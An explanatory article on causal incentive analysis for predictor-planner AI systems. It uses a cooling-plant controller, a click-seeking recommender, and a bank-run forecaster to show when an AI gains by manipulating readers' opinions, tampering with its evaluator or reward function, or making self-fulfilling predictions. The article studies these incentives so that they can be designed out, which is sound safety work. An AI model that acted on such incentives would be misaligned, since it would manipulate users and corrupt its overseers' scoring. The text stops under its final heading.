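# Causal analysis of incentives in AI systems that separate prediction from planning

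## What are the parts of a predictor-planner system, and what is an incentive?

A predictor-planner system is an AI system with two components. The predictor makes forecasts, and the planner chooses actions, usually by comparing the predictor's forecasts for each possible action. Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of causes and effects to work out whether either component would score better by influencing something its designers meant it to leave alone, such as the data it reads or the device that scores it.

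*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the division between prediction and planning to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and use them to try out actions before taking them. Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture turned this idea into a learning system that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Researchers now call a predictor a world model when it forecasts the consequences of actions. In some of the robots that *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) surveys, a policy proposes several sequences of movements, a world model predicts how each would turn out, and the system carries out the one with the best predicted outcome.

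*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. The model approximates how the world changes under an action, and the planner uses those approximations to pick the action that best serves some objective. An engineer can replace either one and keep the other. When the system chooses a bad action, she can ask whether the forecasts or the objective was wrong. Developers often train the two together, but their roles stay distinct.

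The evaluator is whatever computes the score that a component is chosen or trained to maximise, such as a reward function, a reward model or a human judge. The training signal is the data, labels, rewards or selection decisions that change a component's parameters.

### One cycle in a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which all four are easy to find. The system ran the chillers (the machines that cool water for air conditioning) at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

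Every five minutes the controller receives fifty measurements from the plant, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The planner samples about 100,000 permitted actions, each a set of twelve settings. For each action the predictor, a group of neural networks, forecasts 25 quantities: the energy the plant will use over a fixed period ahead, and 24 readings that the building's managers want kept within limits. The planner discards any action whose forecast breaks a limit. It usually takes the remaining action with the highest value of −μ − ασ, where μ is the average energy forecast, σ is the disagreement among the networks and α is a constant. This score favors low energy use and penalizes disagreement among the networks. Occasionally the planner explores instead, using −μ + ασ, which favors actions on which the networks disagree because the results will be informative.

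The building's management system checks the chosen action for safety, sometimes alters it, and passes it to the equipment. The reward for those five minutes is the negative of the energy used. Everything goes into a log, which grows by about 300 entries a day, and each day the networks train from scratch on all the data so far. The next day, the planner acts on forecasts from the new networks.

The networks are the predictor, the search through sampled actions is the planner, and the log is the training signal. There are two evaluators. One scores the predictor by the squared error between its forecasts and the outcomes later logged, and the other scores the planner by energy use. Each part needs its own analysis because a component that gains nothing by wasting electricity may still gain by making the plant easier to forecast.

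In three-month trials, the system used 9% less energy than the existing controllers at the campus and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not from a broad and lasting rollout. The system is also an imperfect illustration, because its predictor forecasts a few totals and extremes but does not simulate the plant step by step, so it is a world model only in a limited sense.

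Language-model agents now run much the same cycle. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the agent drafts an action and a world model predicts the result. The agent receives the prediction only if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. The agent then acts, and the system stores the actual result. When the prediction and the result differ, another language model writes a correction into memory. The world model's parameters never change, so this memory takes the place of the cooling plant's daily retraining.

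### What a part might influence

A component in such a cycle can push on its inputs, its evaluator or its training signal.

A pupil who steers an oral examiner towards the one chapter she has read is influencing her inputs, the questions she is asked. The cooling planner constantly influences its inputs too, because the settings it picks now change the temperatures it receives five minutes later. This is a normal part of controlling a plant. Influence on inputs becomes a concern when a component gains from receiving easy or flattering inputs instead of from doing its task.

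The evaluator is a more obvious target. A car salesman who begs the buyer to tick "very satisfied" can raise his rating without improving the car. The plant's equivalents of that survey are its energy meter and sensors, whose readings can be wrong even without tampering. Luo and colleagues found that the temperature sensors drifted over time and that their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. The 24 limits apply to readings, so a miscalibrated sensor can indicate that a limit is being met when it is not.

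In the plant, whatever chooses the actions also determines the predictor's training data, and therefore which of its errors can be corrected. The old rule-based controller had left many settings unchanged throughout its log. Networks trained on that log often learned to ignore the settings and forecast from the plant's condition alone. They had good error scores but were nearly useless for planning, which depends on knowing what a changed setting would do. The planner's own exploration produced far more varied data, and the team came to favour training on it.

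No one has reported that this controller tampered with anything. It can only change settings on plant equipment, so it cannot alter a meter directly. A system with a wider range of actions might be able to tamper, and whether doing so would raise its score is a question about cause and effect.

### Causal graphs and influence diagrams

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which leads the security company to call.

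An intervention sets one of these variables directly. If you trigger the alarm yourself, the company will call, but that won't cause a burglar to appear. Interventions affect variables downstream but not upstream. Observation is different, because hearing the alarm does make a burglar more likely. Pearl's notation distinguishes the two. P(burglar | alarm) is the probability of a burglar given that the alarm is ringing, and P(burglar | do(alarm)) is the probability given that someone made it ring.

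Planners need the second kind of answer. In the cooling plant, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when demand for cooling is low, and less when demand is high. Someone who sees in the log that two chillers were running might well infer that demand was high. But switching on a second chiller doesn't raise demand, and it wastes energy when demand is low.

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph that also shows an agent's decisions and goals. Decision nodes, usually squares, represent what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent what the agent tries to maximize. All other variables are chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node are dotted and show what information the agent has when it chooses.

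The running example in Everitt, Ortega and colleagues' paper is a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node that affects both fitness and another chance node, the step count on a fitness tracker. Only the step count has a dotted arrow into the decision, so the program must estimate activity from the step count.

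A graph without cycles can represent a cycle like the cooling plant's if each variable is drawn once per time step. Arrows run from today's settings to today's energy use and today's log, and from that log to tomorrow's predictor, but no arrow runs backwards in time.

The modeller still has to choose which parts of the system get their own nodes, and this choice affects what the diagram can show. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, show that the modeller can represent the whole state of the environment as one node or split off the reward function into its own node. Only the second diagram shows that an agent might change the reward function. Similarly, a diagram that includes the energy meter in "the plant" cannot show a reason to interfere with the meter.

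### Incentives without desires

An incentive here is a fact about which behaviour scores best for a given objective in a given environment, rather than a pull that a person feels. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does given what it observes. Each policy π has an expected utility, V(π) = E[ΣU | π], which is the average total of the utility nodes when the agent follows π. The optimal policies are those with the highest V, and an incentive is a property of these policies.

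*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) says that an agent has a response incentive on a variable if *every* optimal policy responds to changes in that variable. A homeowner deciding whether to water his lawn does best by adjusting to the weather forecast, so he has a response incentive on the forecast. He has none on whether the newspaper has arrived. The definition does not depend on what the homeowner feels, so it would apply unchanged to a sprinkler timer. The next section gives the more careful definition needed for incentives to *control* a variable, and a way to test for them using the graph.

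Changing the objective can change the incentives, even if the rest of the system stays the same. For example, if the cooling controller is scored on the electricity bill instead of the energy used, and the price of electricity varies by the hour, the best policies will depend on the time of day.

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on agent incentives gives a starker case, in which two universities both take an applicant's choice of department into account. One does so to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other to skew its intake by gender, since men and women tend to apply to different departments. The causal route from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university has reason to work out the applicant's gender. An outsider may never learn which university she is dealing with, but a developer is better placed to tell such cases apart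 because she chose the objective that the system trains on.

In the series of posts *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues recommend incentives as a guide to behaviour because analysts can identify them without fully understanding a system's internal workings. The analyst needs to know the objective, the information available at each decision, and the causal arrows between variables.

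One objection is that many systems stop learning before anyone uses them, so at that point there is no score left to maximise. Everitt and colleagues, in the paper on safety frameworks, grant that the utility is then "a kind of fiction". They reply that a system with frozen parameters still acts *as if* it were maximising the reward it trained on, so the fiction is useful for predicting what it does. They take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means treating a thing as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour well.

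The reply is reasonable, but it means the method's conclusions hold only to the extent that training has found a near-optimal policy. A weak learner may never discover that some influence would help it. The same paper lists other things the method handles badly, including limited reasoning power, inputs built to fool an imperfect system, and systems that gradually stop being agent-like.

### From decision analysis to AI safety

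Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in decision analysis to help people make better decisions; the standard citation is their 1984 paper. Everitt and colleagues describe their work as inverting that perspective, since they use the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do.

This notation was first applied to AI safety designs in 2019, when a group at DeepMind published the paper on agent incentives and the paper on safety frameworks. The second paper redrew about a dozen proposals for safe AI in the notation, so that readers could see where the proposals' assumptions differed. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies it to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) uses it to represent a world model together with the actions and utilities that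 the model serves.

Systems that separate prediction from planning are of interest because many researchers hope that a very capable predictor can work without having goals. The paper on safety frameworks gives the basic argument that a system that only answers questions does not act on the world directly or plan for the long term. If such a component provides most of the capability, the planner can stay small and restricted. The Scientist AI design, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, rests on the same hope.

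The fullest early statement is Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Separate services would supply a world model, plans and decisions, each with a bounded task and limited resources. In his example of engineering design, one component turns a client's wishes into a technical specification, and others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. No component has the task of improving itself or steering the world at large. Drexler expected optimisation to keep components focused on their tasks, since effort spent on anything else reduces efficiency.

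Drexler also addressed the worry that a planning service would manipulate its clients. Advice optimised to produce a result is also optimised to be accepted, so he proposed optimising it for the result *given that the client follows it*. The expected outcome of an action, once taken, does not depend on how likely the client was to take it, so advice does not score higher for being more persuasive.

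It is not clear how cleanly a system can separate knowledge from choice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone changes parts of their environment. Under fairly mild conditions, the behaviour of such an agent determines an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility, with less error the closer the agent is to optimal. A planner that handles many such changes without help must therefore have its own world model, even if its designers did not give it one.

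Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that services coupled together might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. The diagram of his proposal in the safety-frameworks paper gives every service its own decision and utility, and one service's output feeds into the next. It has no node for a goal of the collection as a whole.

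## How does a causal influence diagram show an incentive?

The arrows in an influence diagram show which variables affect which, but not how large each effect is or whether it is positive or negative. Incentives depend on both. For example, a company that earns money from clicks gains by changing its readers' opinions only if the change brings more clicks. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues therefore define incentives on a model that has equations as well as arrows, and work out how much an analyst can learn from the arrows alone.

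### Equations behind the arrows

The fuller model starts from Pearl's structural causal model. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller has left out. The noise terms are independent of one another and follow a given probability distribution. They are the only source of randomness, so their values determine the values of all the other variables.

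Take a recommender that picks one post for a reader. This is a stripped-down version of an example from Everitt and colleagues, with invented numbers. The decision d is 0 for a neutral post and 1 for a provocative one. O is the reader's opinion afterwards, 0 if it is mild and 1 if it is inflamed. Leaving out the noise, the equations are:

O = d

clicks = 1 + 2O − 0.5d

A provocative post inflames the reader, which leads to two more clicks. The post is also slightly worse, which reduces the number of clicks by 0.5.

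An intervention replaces one equation and keeps the others. Under do(O = 0), the reader's opinion is 0 whatever the post, while clicks depend on O and d as before. A soft intervention uses a new function instead of a constant. For example, it could make opinion respond to posts in the opposite way.

In a structural causal influence model, the decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy. The policy supplies that equation and turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, from which the analyst can compute expected utility. Here the neutral post earns 1 click and the provocative post earns 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the optimal policy is to publish the provocative post.

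### Which observations matter

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by seeing it before deciding. To test for this, the analyst compares the highest achievable expected utility with and without an arrow from the variable to the decision. This test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle.

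The graphical test for value of information is harder than the others because information, unlike influence, can travel both ways along an arrow, as with the burglar and the alarm in the previous section. Whether information gets past a variable in the middle of a path depends on how the arrows meet there. If they run in a line through the middle variable, or both point away from it, information passes until someone observes that variable, which blocks the path. If both arrows point into the middle variable, the path is blocked until someone observes that variable or one of its later effects. For example, a burglary and an earthquake are unrelated until the alarm rings, but after that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Observing the security company's call, a later effect of the alarm, opens the path too. Two variables are *d-separated* when every path between them is blocked.

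An observation is *requisite* if, given the decision and all the other observations, it is not d-separated from the utility nodes that the decision can affect. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues give the calorie program from the previous section a further input, an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count alone. The step count is requisite because it is informative about physical activity, which affects fitness. The distance estimate is nonrequisite because the only path that could carry information from it to fitness runs back through the step count, which the program already sees.

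There is always an optimal policy that ignores every nonrequisite observation. Deleting the arrows from those observations into the decision therefore does not lower the best achievable utility, and the resulting graph is called the *minimal reduction*.

A variable can have value of information in a graph exactly when it would be requisite if the agent observed it. Physical activity meets this condition, although the program cannot observe it. The program will therefore benefit from inferring activity from what it does observe. Value of information can also be a warning that the agent may find a way to observe the variable directly, as a poker player might sneak a look at an opponent's cards.

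The previous section introduced *response incentives* with the homeowner and his lawn. A variable can have one exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) from the variable to the decision.

In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of her education and, through it, her grades. Gender has no effect on grades. School is therefore requisite and gender is not, so the minimal reduction keeps the path from race through school to the predicted grade but removes the arrow from gender. Every optimal predictor may have to respond to race, but at least one does not depend on gender. A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute would have changed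 the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race. It also gives race value of information, which it previously lacked because the school already provided all the information about grades that race could. So if an engineer later adds an input that correlates with race, the unfairness may well return. In other settings a response incentive is desirable, such as when a designer wants the system to respond to someone pressing its shutdown button.

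### What an agent would control if it could

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by choosing the variable's function as well as its own policy. In symbols, X has value of control if

max over π of E(U) < max over π and g of E(U with g in place of X's function)

where π is the agent's policy, U is its total utility, and g is any soft intervention on X. The literature on decision analysis describes this as the price that a decision-maker should be willing to pay a wizard to control X for her. In the recommender example, a wizard could inflame the reader's opinion directly. The recommender could then show the neutral post and collect 1 + 2 = 3 clicks instead of 2.5, so the wizard's services are worth half a click.

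A variable in a graph can have value of control exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to a utility node, possibly through the decision. The fitness tracker's firmware has value of control for the calorie program because better firmware would make the step count more accurate, which would improve the calorie recommendation and hence the user's fitness. A better distance estimate would not help the program, because the minimal reduction has no arrow from that estimate to the decision.

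A variable can be worth observing without being worth controlling. Everitt and colleagues give an example in their 2019 paper. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise that the tracker may have missed, so the program benefits from observing them, but dirtying the clothes by other means would not make anyone fitter. A variable can also be worth controlling but not worth observing. If the program already knows the firmware in full, it gains nothing from learning about the firmware's designer, though a more skilled designer would have made a better tracker.

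That paper treated value of control as an incentive and called it an "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this overstates what drives an agent's choices. For example, a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once, even when no move could bring that about. A useful prediction of the program's play should leave out gains it cannot achieve.

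### What an agent gains by controlling

For an agent to have an *instrumental control incentive* on X, X must be useful to control and the agent must be able to affect it. The agent's influence on X is hard to separate from everything else its decision does. For example, showing a provocative post changes the reader's opinion and also gives her a worse post to read, so the analysis has to determine how much of the result comes through her opinion.

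The definition uses a counterfactual within a counterfactual. Write X(d) for the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. Write U[X(d)] for the utility if X took that value while the actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation s that the agent might face and some alternative decision d for which

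E(U[X(d)] | s) ≠ E(U | s)

In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through a variable X and one that affects it in all other ways. If changing the copy that works through X would change the agent's utility, there is an incentive on X.

The recommender's optimal choice is the provocative post, which gives O = 1 and 2.5 clicks. If the recommender still shows that post but the reader's opinion responds as though the post had been neutral, then O = 0 and the post earns 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 clicks. Because the number of clicks changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

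Because the formula has "≠" rather than "<", it does not predict that the agent will push X in a particular direction. Suppose that a provocative post directly reduced clicks by three instead of by half a click, so that clicks = 1 + 2O − 3d. Provoking the reader would now yield 0 clicks and the neutral post would yield 1, so an optimal recommender would choose the neutral post. Yet the neutral post would yield 3 clicks if her opinion responded as though the post had been provocative. The recommender therefore still has an incentive on opinion, but the direct loss of clicks from provoking her outweighs it.

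A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node. X can be the utility node at the end of the path. This test does not require the graph's minimal reduction.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about her students' test results. Her decision affects attendance, and attendance affects results, so she may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, so it has value of control, but there is no control incentive because she cannot influence it. The reviews of her latest paper have neither because they don't affect the students' results.

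### Why a missing path settles the matter

If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, there is no incentive, because at least one part of the path is missing, either from the decision to X or from X to utility. If there is no path from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so X(d) equals X and U[X(d)] equals U. If there is no path from X to any utility node, then changing X does not change utility, so U[X(d)] again equals U. In either case, both sides of the formula are equal for every policy and every d. The proof relies only on the graph, so it holds for any equations that fit the graph.

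The test is sound, meaning that there is no incentive where it finds no path. It is also complete, meaning that wherever it finds a path, some set of equations on that graph produces an incentive. No test based only on the arrows could therefore rule out more. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing such a set of equations. The decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X responded as though the choice had been 0, utility would fall to 0, so there is an incentive on X.

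A path shows that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues say that such a graph "admits" the incentive. Whether the incentive is present depends on the equations. If the modeller draws an arrow from opinion to clicks but the true coefficient is 0 instead of 2, the graph admits an incentive on opinion that the recommender doesn't have. The method still suits safety work reasonably well, because a designer who finds a path knows what to investigate and can prove the incentive is gone by removing every path. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that the method can overestimate incentives in this way. They cite Christopher Meek's result that almost all probability distributions on a graph make d-connected variables dependent, and they think a similar result is likely to hold for incentives, though they don't prove it. If it does hold, the method would overestimate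 incentives only when the equations are rather special.

The tests for the other three concepts are also sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Proving that the test for value of information is complete requires showing that observing X can give the agent a reason to decide differently. Showing that utility can depend on X is not enough, because an agent may learn something about its future utility without gaining such a reason. According to Everitt and colleagues, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen missed this step when they attempted a proof in 1999.

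### Scoring clicks by the original opinion

Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to design a recommender that seeks clicks but has no incentive to change the reader's opinion. The evaluator would reward the clicks she would have made with her original opinion, as predicted by a separately trained model of her preferences, rather than the clicks she actually makes.

In the example, the original opinion is 0, so the score becomes 1 + 2 × 0 − 0.5d. The neutral post now scores 1 and the provocative post scores 0.5, so the neutral post becomes the optimal choice. We can check for an incentive by keeping the neutral post but letting the reader's opinion respond as though the post had been provocative. Her opinion becomes 1, but the score stays at 1 because it no longer depends on her new opinion, so the recommender no longer has a control incentive on her opinion. On the graph, an arrow to the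 score from the original opinion, which the post cannot affect, replaces the one from the influenced opinion. The recommender still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, which makes it choose posts that the reader likes.

Scoring a recommender on the reader's original opinion can reduce clicks. A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's post *counterfactual control incentives* describes a recommender that chooses a chain of five posts, each reached by a link in the one before. The reader follows a link to a cat post 50% of the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time, but once she has read one panda post, she follows every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts earn just under 1. A recommender scored on her original opinion assumes a 40% chance that she follows each panda link, so it shows the cat posts.

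The redesign works only if the preference model predicts what the original reader would do. Click records from existing sites already include the effects of earlier posts on readers, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts that readers saw individually. The commenter who wrote about the pandas accepts that this would work but notes that it leaves far less training data, which could make the recommender much worse.

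Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that opinions stay the same. Suppose the provocative post directly attracts half a click more than the neutral one, so that clicks = 1 + 2O + 0.5d. Under the redesigned score, it gets 1.5 against 1, so the recommender shows it and the reader's opinion still becomes inflamed. The change in opinion is now a side effect that contributes nothing to the score. Armstrong and Gorman object that the result can sometimes look just like deliberate manipulation, and their exchange with the framework's developers led to the word "instrumental" in the concept's name. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a separate notion, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence contributes to its score. Later work on path-specific objectives generalises the redesign by removing chosen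 causal paths from what the agent optimises.

### A predictor that cannot reach its labels

The gap between value of control and a control incentive is especially important for predictors. Suppose a predictor trains on a fixed log of past outcomes, as the cooling plant's networks do on any given day. A label in the log is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the predictor has no information about which. Its best forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If it could set the label to 1, it would forecast 1 and make no error. The label therefore has value of control, even though the predictor can't change it.

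The label is already recorded when the predictor makes its forecast. The graph has an arrow from the label to the score but no path from the forecast to the label, so the predictor has no instrumental control incentive on the label. This is the formal basis for the hope that a predictor can be very capable without having an incentive to steer events.

That hope depends on the graph having no arrow from forecast to outcome. If someone reads the forecast before the outcome occurs and acts on it, the graph gains that arrow. This completes a path from forecast through outcome to score, so the graph admits a control incentive on the outcome. In the simplest case, the outcome follows the forecast, so a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 1 and no error. If the outcome had responded as though the forecast were 0, the error would have been 1. Adding the arrow creates the incentive without changing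 the scoring rule or the predictor's objective.

Value of control is useful even where an agent seems powerless, because it identifies the variables that the agent would gain from controlling if the modeller had overlooked an arrow. Modellers do overlook arrows. For example, Everitt and colleagues (2019) mention that a player of *Super Mario World* can make the game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A diagram of the game as its designers understood it would have no path from the controller to the program that keeps score.

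### Strength, structure and other decision-makers

The graphical tests give only a yes-or-no result. If an inflamed opinion added a thousandth of a click instead of two clicks, the diagram would be the same, and the incentive would still be present under the definition. An analyst who wants to know whether the incentive is large enough to matter must estimate the equations.

The modeller must also know the causal structure, and data about behaviour may not be enough to reveal it. In the recommender example, O always equals d, so 1 + 2O − 0.5d always equals 1 + 1.5d. A modeller could therefore draw clicks as depending on the post alone, with no arrow from opinion to clicks. Her model would correctly predict clicks and opinions under every policy, but it would show no incentive on opinion. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* uses a similar pair of diagrams to explain why Everitt and colleagues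 require every arrow to be causal, which earlier work on influence diagrams did not. They add that the problem is milder for AI systems, since many of the causal relationships follow from how the designer built the agent and its objective. That seems right for the arrow from a reward function to a score, but less so for the arrow from a post to a reader's opinion. Diagrams are also poorly suited to situations in which the arrows change as events unfold.

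The basic theory covers one decision by one agent, but an analyst can apply it to an agent that makes many decisions by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. She then cannot tell which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, she can analyse one decision at a time and hold the others fixed. *MONA* (2025) takes this second approach to a training method that scores each action on its immediate result and an overseer's approval, but not on later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which trains on the sum of its rewards over time, has a control incentive on every state and reward that follows its action. Under the *MONA* method, the only paths from an action to its utility run through the state it immediately produces, so the agent has no control incentive on any later state.

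Holding the other decisions fixed is harder to justify when they would adapt. A card player who secretly sees her opponents' hands can only gain. But if the opponents know she can see them, they will play more cautiously and she may end up worse off, in which case the information has negative value. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent among other agents can also behave as if it had a control incentive that the single-decision test doesn't detect. They consider the test safe when no other part of the system adapts to the hypothetical change. The cooling plant doesn't meet this condition over any period longer than a day, because its networks retrain on the results of the planner's actions.

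Extensions exist but are incomplete. There is a complete test for value of information for a single agent that makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it knew before. Carey takes some steps towards a test for agents that forget, but leaves the general case open. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a sound and complete account of the interventions a designer could make to change the incentives of several decision-makers.

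## When does a predictor gain by changing what it predicts?

A predictor has a control incentive on an outcome only if its forecast can affect that outcome before the evaluator scores the forecast. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues compare a diagram of supervised learning, where the labels do not depend on the system's answers, with one of online prediction, where the labels arise after people have used those answers. Their example is a system that forecasts share prices, where each label is a price that forms after traders have acted on the forecast. Only the online-prediction diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, so the incentive can arise only there.

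A forecast can affect whether it comes true. Traders who act on a price forecast may make it wrong, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on agent incentives. But if a trusted system forecasts that a company will be bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system then earns full reward for a self-fulfilling prediction.

A predictor trained only on old records can still move share prices once traders read its forecasts, but it acts as if its forecasts had no effect on prices. In a predictor-planner system, forecasts can also affect outcomes through the planner, which uses them to choose actions.

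### A bank run

Suppose that a predictor announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and that a higher p leads more depositors to withdraw their money. The bank then fails with probability

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

The evaluator uses squared error, so the predictor's error is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. Lower is better. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² + q(1 − 2p)

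= p² + (0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − 2p)

= 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Announced probability p | Resulting probability of failure q | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after the predictor announces it. It also has the highest expected error. The forecasts with the lowest expected error are 0 and 1, although each is wrong by ten percentage points.

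The bank survives nine times in ten after a forecast of 0 and fails nine times in ten after a forecast of 1, so the two forecasts have the same expected error. If the probability of failure were slightly higher, at 0.15 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of 0 would have an expected error of 0.15 and a forecast of 1 an expected error of 0.05. The predictor would then score better by forecasting 1, which makes the bank likely to fail.

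Applying the definition confirms that the predictor has an instrumental control incentive on the bank's failure. If the forecast stays at 0 but the bank responds as though it had been 1, the expected error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The same happens if the forecast stays at 1 but the bank responds as though it had been 0.

The extreme forecasts have the lowest expected error here because depositors respond so strongly. If q = 0.5 + s(p − 0.5), where s is the strength of the response, the expected error is 0.25 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)². When s is above 0.5, as in the example, moving the forecast away from 0.5 reduces the error. When s is below 0.5, the self-consistent forecast scores best.

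That second result holds only if the self-consistent forecast is exactly 0.5. At any other value, even a weak response makes some other forecast score better.

### Why a proper scoring rule loses its guarantee

Squared error is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best, on average, by reporting the true probability. The reason becomes clear if the expected error is split into two terms:

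(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. A weather forecaster cannot change the second term, because her forecast does not affect the rain. She can only reduce the first, which is smallest when p = q.

When the forecast affects the outcome, q changes with p, so the predictor can reduce the second term too. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.5 has a first term of 0 and a second term of 0.25. A forecast of 0 has a first term of 0.01 and a second term of 0.09. The forecast of 0 is slightly less accurate, but its total is lower because it makes the bank's outcome much more predictable.

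*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating a yes-or-no outcome in this way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyze the problem more generally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They assume that the forecaster knows how each report would change the outcome and picks the one with the highest expected score. They prove that, under mild conditions on how the world responds and excluding reports at the very ends of the scale, the best report is almost never self-consistent.

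Near a self-consistent forecast, a small change in p barely affects (p − q)², so any change in expected error comes almost entirely from q(1 − q). At that forecast, expected error changes with p at the rate s(1 − 2p), where s is the rate at which q rises with p. This is zero only if the forecast has no influence or p is 0.5. For example, if the self-consistent forecast is 0.3 and s is positive, the predictor can lower its expected error by announcing slightly less than 0.3.

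Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the distortion. For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most s/2, where s is now the fastest rate at which the probability changes with the forecast. If s is less than 1, the best-scoring forecast is also within s/(2(1 − s)) of the self-consistent one.

A bank in deeper trouble but less sensitive to forecasts might have q = 0.7 + 0.2p, which makes the two limits 0.1 and 0.125. The self-consistent forecast is 0.875, with an expected error of about 0.109. A forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.1, so the predictor does better by announcing that failure is certain. The forecast is then 0.1 above the true probability of 0.9 and 0.125 above the self-consistent forecast, exactly reaching both limits.

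Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations with two outcomes that the limits can be reached for s up to 0.5. Above that, the limits become loose because a forecast must be between 0 and 1. For the first bank, with s = 0.8, the limit on the gap is 0.4 but the actual gap is 0.1.

The paper also reports a simulation of forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Sizeable distortions were therefore common in this model, but the responses were random rather than modelled on any real audience, so the simulation doesn't establish how common such distortions are in practice.

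Changing the proper scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the forecast that scores best is as close as desired to the resulting probability. But the reward for accuracy must then vary enormously across the probability scale. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability arbitrarily small. The smallest gap that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. This is why most proposed remedies change the question or the conditions under which the predictor earns its score.

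### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

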